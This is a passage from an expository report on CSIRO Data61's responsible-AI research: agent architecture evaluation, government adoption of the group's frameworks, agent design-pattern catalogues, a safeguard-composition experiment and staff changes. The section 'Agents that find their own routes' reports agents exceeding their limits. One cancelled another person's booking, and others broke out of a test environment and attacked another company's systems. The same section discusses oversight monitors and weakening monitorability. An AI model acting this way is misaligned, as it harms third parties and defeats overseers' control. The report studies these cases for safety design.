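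*AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presented a more detailed method, adapted from the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, an established way of examining a software design before anyone builds it. Rick Kazman, one of the creators of the original method, is a co-author. The team reviewed 119 studies of architecture evaluation and concluded that existing methods did not suit agents without changes. An ordinary program has a fixed structure that evaluators can inspect, whereas an agent may assemble a new sequence of steps for every request. Architects cannot approve each sequence, so they have to concentrate on the guardrails that limit all of them.

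The method uses scenarios, each with a source, a stimulus, an environment, the affected part of the agent, the desired response and a measure. Lu and colleagues provided eleven general scenarios for qualities from accuracy to contestability, and accepted a scenario only if the situation had occurred in a deployed agent. A team using the method then turns these into specific scenarios.

They tried this on Luna, an assistant that advises Australian tax professionals and cites the tax office's legal database. They worked with Luna's architects, developers and product managers to choose seven qualities, which did not include safety, security, fairness or availability.

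In an efficiency scenario, a tax professional asks Luna about vehicle deductions during the busy filing season. Luna has answered the question before and should deliver its earlier advice from memory in under a second. The scenario tests the decision to reuse stored answers instead of working each one out again. A second scenario, on accuracy, requires Luna to retrieve the latest regulations and get at least 95% of its answers and references right. If the vehicle rules change after Luna stores an answer, that answer will be wrong. The architect must then decide when stored answers expire, or have Luna check the database first and accept a slower reply.

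Lu and colleagues report that the walkthrough exposed several tensions in the architecture and led to specific design decisions. They judged qualitatively whether the revised design satisfied each scenario. Figures such as 95% are targets from the project's requirements and governance needs, not measurements of Luna. Two co-authors work for Empathetic AI, the company behind Luna, which gave the evaluators good access but makes their judgment of the method's usefulness less independent.

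Luna, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had a narrow job and an authoritative database to check against. A tax professional could look up the rule Luna cited and see whether its advice was right. Agents with broader goals and more freedom are harder to check.

### Agents that find their own routes

In August 2026, Zhu wrote about such agents in CSIRO's *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (2026), which first appeared in The Conversation. He described an Australian who asked a personal assistant to book gym classes. The agent found that the booking software did not enforce the limits it displayed, and booked further ahead than members were supposed to. When the user asked to be moved up a waiting list, it cancelled another member's reservation. In a more serious case, OpenAI gave agents cybersecurity problems to solve. The agents broke out of the test environment,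 inferred that another company, Hugging Face, might hold the solutions, and attacked its systems.

These cases show a weakness in lists of forbidden actions. Few designers would think to write "do not cancel other people's bookings" before an agent had done it. Zhu prefers to check an agent's plan once it has one. He discusses a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for a supervisory AI that has no goals of its own and estimates the consequences of what an agent intends to do. Zhu argues that anticipating every strange strategy is hard, but that spotting the problem is much easier once the plan mentions someone else's booking.

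He does not think such a supervisor is enough, because it can be wrong too. He and his colleagues at CSIRO want to combine AI supervisors with software rules, cybersecurity controls, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps. This is the Swiss cheese argument again, with people and institutions among the layers. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) offers some evidence for his caution about supervisors that look ahead. Checks can also fail by being too strict. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers.

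Zhu also wants organisations and countries to be able to govern the supervisory systems instead of leaving this to an overseas provider. This would settle who can stop an agent, which matters if the provider's interests differ from the country's. It would not make the supervisor better at recognising a bad plan, and a country that insisted on training its own might end up with a weaker one. The cost of a sovereign model was already noted in the reference architecture.

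Oversight is harder when a plan is too complex for the overseer to judge. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for having people or less capable systems supervise more capable ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that the leading techniques might not scale to superhuman systems, and that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing AIs. In debate, one of these techniques, AI systems argue a question before a weaker judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, showed that a debate can reach the correct verdict and still leave the debaters room to influence the judge in other ways, so evaluators should examine the whole exchange.

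An architect can follow a design pattern and have a second model review an agent's plan, but the pattern doesn't show whether that model would notice a subtle problem. The black box recorder has a similar limit, since a full record is useful only if investigators can understand it. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that this is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch an agent doing something undesirable are weakening in the leading models, some faster than expected.

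Limits on what an agent can reach depend less on understanding the agent. A $500 spending cap on the weekend agent works even if no one can follow its reasoning, as long as the agent can't get around the cap. The agents got out of OpenAI's test environment, which was also a limit of this kind.

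## Who took up the work, and how the group changed, 2022 to 2026

Evidence of the group's influence comes in four forms. Researchers cite its papers and juries give them prizes, so specialists have evidently read the work and some admire it. Officials mention it in government documents, which shows that they consulted it, but not that they changed anything because of it. Governments and the United Nations have appointed Zhu and Lu to expert bodies, a sign of trust in the two of them more than in any pattern. Finally, researchers with no ties to CSIRO might adopt the group's terms, which would be good evidence that people find the patterns useful, because nobody has to use another researcher's vocabulary.

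### Prizes and citations

*IEEE Software*, a magazine for software practitioners, chose the group's paper on a reference architecture for systems built on foundation models as its best of 2024, according to CSIRO's staff page on Lu. Zhu also shared two conference prizes in 2025, for papers that don't concern the patterns. One was for a way of altering data so that AI models cannot usefully learn from it, and the other was for software that works out what a person did on a computer from a screen recording.

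The award for the 2016 blockchain paper came ten years after publication. That makes it more informative than most paper awards, which juries decide before anyone has had much time to use the work. The responsible AI catalogue is too recent for a ten-year award.

A citation is weaker evidence of approval than a prize, because researchers sometimes cite a work only to explain what is wrong with it, as happened with Yue Liu's catalogue of agent patterns.

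### Use by governments and investors

Lu's staff page says the responsible AI catalogue was "adopted" by the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). The federal, state and territory governments wrote the framework together as a common approach to checking public sector AI. They drew mainly on their existing practices and list the catalogue as one of six publications they also used. Another is a guide to the ethics principles, written by Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and released jointly with the National AI Centre. Gradient Institute's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* (2024) claims "key contributions" to the same framework, based on that guide and a paper on algorithmic bias.

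The framework sets out 27 practices under Australia's eight ethics principles but does not trace any of them to a particular pattern. Under the framework, governments should be ready to disengage a system quickly when they find a problem they cannot resolve, which is one purpose of the catalogue's decision mode switcher. They might also use secure aggregation to protect privacy, as in one of Sin Kit Lo's patterns. But off switches and secure aggregation are both older than the catalogue, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. The framework also deliberately omits technical detail, so a public servant would have to go to the catalogue for ways to switch a system off.

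The framework gives more prominence to another part of the group's 2023 book than to the catalogue. It has a panel on CSIRO's guidelines for diversity and inclusion in AI, by Zowghi and da Rimini, and cites them as a chapter of the book. "Consulted" would describe the framework's use of the catalogue more accurately than "adopted".

Lu's page lists a second adopter, the National AI Centre's Digital Pathways. CSIRO was hosting the centre in 2023, when the catalogue came out, so this is not quite an outside endorsement.

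The claim about New South Wales (NSW) is harder to confirm. According to Lu's page, the state used an adapted version of the question bank in its AI Assurance Framework. Lee and colleagues had certainly taken some of their original questions from that framework. The state has since redesigned it as the AI Assessment Framework. In *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, the NSW Government credits its own Office for AI with developing the new version and describes the redesign as a partnership with Data61.

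CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI* gives a fuller account and gives the state much of the credit. In that account, NSW officials supplied the core concept, the method for judging risk and the overall structure, and Data61 refined the logic, adjusted the scoring and tested the result. Neither government body mentions the question bank.

The new framework separates intrinsic risks from design risks. Deciding who gets emergency housing, for example, is risky whether a computer or a person does it. Letting an AI system decide without a means of appeal adds a design risk, which the agency can reduce. An official answers a short set of yes-or-no questions about the context, and the tool selects relevant follow-up questions from a much larger pool. Its designers asked about underlying conditions rather than whether an agency had used a particular safeguard. Lee and colleagues had warned that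 yes-or-no questions can encourage box-ticking, so CSIRO's experience with the question bank may have helped even if its questions were not reused.

Data61 tested the logic on more than 2,400 use cases. Only 20 of these were reference cases, chosen to check whether the framework could recognise known high, medium and low risks. CSIRO reports that the framework consistently identified the high-risk cases but gives no error rate. The state reports that an assessment now takes less than 30 minutes instead of days. This is the clearest case of public servants using a tool that draws on Data61's methods, but it is evidence for the unit's work on risk assessment, not for the question bank.

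Zhu's staff page lists a contribution to Australia's voluntary AI safety standard. InnovationAus' *CSIRO teams with UTS on AI safety standard* is evidence of CSIRO's involvement. It reports that CSIRO worked with the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney and held at least a dozen roundtables with a wider network. The resulting *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) has ten "guardrails". These are practices for an organisation, such as keeping records, unlike the guardrails in the group's agent designs.

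Two of the ten guardrails cover topics the group had worked on. Under Guardrail 7, organisations should let people challenge an AI system's decisions. Under Guardrail 8, they should share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain, which is also the purpose of the group's AI bill of materials. However, the first version was mainly for organisations that use AI. The department postponed the more complex guidance for developers, the group's main audience, until the next version.

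The standard was the government's main guidance for little more than a year. In October 2025 the National AI Centre, by then part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, released an update called *Guidance for AI Adoption*. The department now marks the original as no longer in use and refers readers to the centre's Essential AI Practices.

The National AI Centre thanks Data61, the Human Technology Institute and Gradient Institute for their expertise in its *Acknowledgements*. Gradient Institute developed the foundations and templates with the centre, and more than 160 organisations took part in consultations on the rest. Data61's Privacy Technology Group worked closely with the centre on the update, according to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*. That is a different team from Lu's, so the thanks to Data61 are little evidence of her group's influence.

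Outside government, the group built its investor framework with Alphinity, an Australian investment manager. The framework adds responsible AI to the environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters on which investors already assess companies. The group published it in 2024 in a report with Cairns and Nottage of Alphinity. There is little evidence that the framework has been used. CSIRO's staff pages list adopters for the catalogue and the question bank, but none for the framework.

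### Seats on expert bodies

According to CSIRO, Zhu represents Australia on the Expert Advisory Panel of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI and its risks. Lu is one of 40 experts on the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the only one from Australia. She leads its Working Group 4, on Security, Systems, and Environmental Implications.

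These posts let two software engineers advise governments that may never read a pattern catalogue. Outsiders can seldom tell what any one member changed in a panel's report, so the appointments are better evidence of the engineers' reputation than of their influence. Zhu has also worked on standards, which companies may later follow. He chaired Standards Australia's blockchain committee from 2016 to 2024 and has contributed to international AI standards.

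### Later catalogues of agent patterns

Researchers elsewhere have kept collecting patterns for agents, but they mostly use their own names for them. Two of these researchers, Milosevic and Rabhi, work at UNSW, where Zhu is a conjoint professor. Their *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (2026) presents 46 patterns, and none of its 39 references is to a CSIRO paper. They write that the use of design patterns in agentic AI is "limited to simple ones" such as tool use and reflection. This overlooks Liu's 18 patterns, which appeared in 2024.

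Their main addition is a set of formal rules, adapted from an international standard for describing large computer systems. Each participant, human or AI, holds tokens that stand for duties, permissions and prohibitions. In their example, agents match patients to clinical trials. Every AI agent holds an "embargo" on the final decision to enrol a patient, and a physician holds the "burden" of making it. Software can check these tokens while the system runs. Liu's catalogue also has a pattern for human review, but it is written for architects, and a computer cannot check whether a system complies with it.

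In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), Huang and Zhou of A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, cite Liu's catalogue but object that its categories form a flat list. They classify each pattern by its purpose (seven functions, such as memory or governance) and by how its steps connect (six arrangements, such as a chain or a loop). This gives a grid of 42 cells, 28 of which hold a named pattern.

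They argue that one arrangement can serve very different purposes. A central agent that hands out work to others may be carrying out a plan or consulting specialists. The two systems look the same in a diagram but fail in different ways. A bad plan may lead the workers to do the wrong tasks perfectly, whereas a poor choice of specialist may spoil only one part of the answer.

The objection is a fair criticism of how Liu's catalogue is organised, but a less fair one of its contents, which include a decision model for choosing between the patterns. Huang and Zhou admit that their two axes are not perfectly independent, since governance patterns, for example, tend to have only a few of the six arrangements.

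They coined 15 of their 28 names. The only one of Liu's names with an obvious counterpart in the grid is retrieval augmented generation, a term that other researchers had introduced in 2020. Some of the ideas match under different names. In Huang and Zhou's "generator-critic", one step produces a draft and another criticises it. Liu calls this self-reflection when the same model does both and cross-reflection when the critic is a different model. A solution that separate teams describe probably recurs in practice. But a developer who reads both catalogues has to translate between them, so the group has not given the field a common vocabulary for agents.

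### An experiment on combining patterns

In October 2026 Huang and Zhou published a sequel with colleagues from industry, *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (Huang, Ru and colleagues, 2026). It cites no CSIRO work. Its catalogue has 27 patterns, because they decided that observability, the recording and monitoring of what a system does, applies everywhere and does not belong in one cell. They also built small systems and introduced faults to test whether combinations of patterns could handle them.

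One of the three systems publishes maps, and the other two update business records and pass files between agents. The map-publishing software may report success even when the map is blank, so an agent that relies on the report will tell its user that the job is done. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. Information checks confirm that the system has the right data or result, for instance by opening the map and looking at the image. Execution controls govern how the work proceeds, such as by retrying after a known error and stopping at an unknown one.

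Each system ran 12 families of scenarios, from normal operation to several faults at once, with ten variants of each. All ten variants in a family gave the same result, so the table counts families. A system handles a family correctly if it completes the task or rightly refuses or stops. The figures in brackets count false successes, where the system reports that it has finished but the result is wrong.

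| System | No added safeguards | Information checks only | Execution controls only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business records | 2 (8) | 6 (6) | 6 (4) | 11 (1) |
| Shared files | 2 (5) | 6 (2) | 7 (5) | 11 (1) |
| Map publishing | 1 (8) | 4 (1) | 2 (10) | 11 (1) |

Every system handled 11 of the 12 families correctly with both safeguards, while the simple baselines handled 2, 2 and 1. On the maps, execution controls alone increased false successes from eight to ten. The system got past a temporary publishing failure by retrying, then reported success without looking at the faulty map.

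Huang and colleagues also calculated whether the two safeguards do more together than their separate gains would suggest. If Y is the number of families in which the system completes the task, leaving out refusals and stops, the extra benefit is

I = Y(both) − Y(checks only) − Y(controls only) + Y(neither)

For the maps, the extra benefit is 8 − 1 − 2 + 1 = 6 families. The checks find a blank map but cannot repair it, and the controls can repair it only if it has been found. For the business records, the extra benefit is one family. For the shared files it is zero, because the safeguards there deal with separate problems.

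All three systems failed when the evidence they relied on was wrong. For example, a map of the wrong place passes the check if the image looks normal. Even when nothing went wrong, the safeguards increased the number of operations from two to five for a business record, from six to twelve for a shared file and from one to three for a map.

These results show that the safeguards work against the faults in the experiment. Huang and colleagues chose those faults because the safeguards should address them, and no language model took part, so the score of 11 out of 12 does not predict how often a real agent would succeed. The results also do not show that the framework helps engineers design better systems, because an experienced engineer might have added the same checks and retries without seeing a catalogue.

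To find out, Huang and colleagues propose a trial in which engineers build systems using an ordinary checklist, a flat list of patterns, or the same patterns arranged on the two axes. Everyone would get the same requirements and time. They suggest starting with perhaps 24 engineers, but have not run the trial.

The experiment covered the experimenters' own patterns, so it isn't evidence for or against Liu's. A similar trial could use Liu's catalogue as the flat list. The result for the maps is still a useful warning to anyone combining patterns, as is Compagnucci and colleagues' finding that some of Lo's patterns work less well together.

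### Departures and the end of Data61

Data61, the CSIRO unit that housed the group, was shrinking as the group's public standing rose. Its director, Whittle, left on 14 November 2025 after more than five years at CSIRO, on the same day as the head of CSIRO's manufacturing research, Information Age reported. Whittle's deputy, Aaron Quigley, had moved to the Australian National University the month before. In an email to staff, two CSIRO executives credited Whittle with building the country's largest responsible AI team. Zhu took over as acting director of Data61 and led it into 2026.

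The CSIRO Staff Association, the agency's union, puts the losses at about 120 people since July 2024. It counts 59 resignations, 42 fixed-term contracts that were not renewed, seven retirements and ten casual workers, which makes 118. The union says CSIRO admitted to the figure of 120 in November 2025, but a CSIRO spokesperson would not confirm it to the news site InnovationAus in April 2026. The Community and Public Sector Union estimated that Data61 had lost around 20% of its staff.

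These figures cover the whole unit, and neither union says how many people worked on responsible AI. Early-career researchers were the largest category, with 28 roles. That could matter for the group because its junior members often do the detailed work, as Lo did on federated learning while a doctoral student.

In 2026 CSIRO decided to merge Data61 with its manufacturing unit to form CSIRO Technology. It said the merger would strengthen the impact of both, and CSIRO (2026) wrote in a May newsletter that the Data61 name would be phased out. The union saw the merger as the end of the "Data61 experiment". Lu's group continued after the merger, and Zhu is again a research director.

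Zhu is also on the leadership team of the Responsible AI Research Centre in Adelaide. The South Australian Government, the University of Adelaide and CSIRO fund the centre, according to Quigley, who worked on it while at Data61. Because two of its funders are outside CSIRO, the centre may depend less on the agency's budget than Data61 did.
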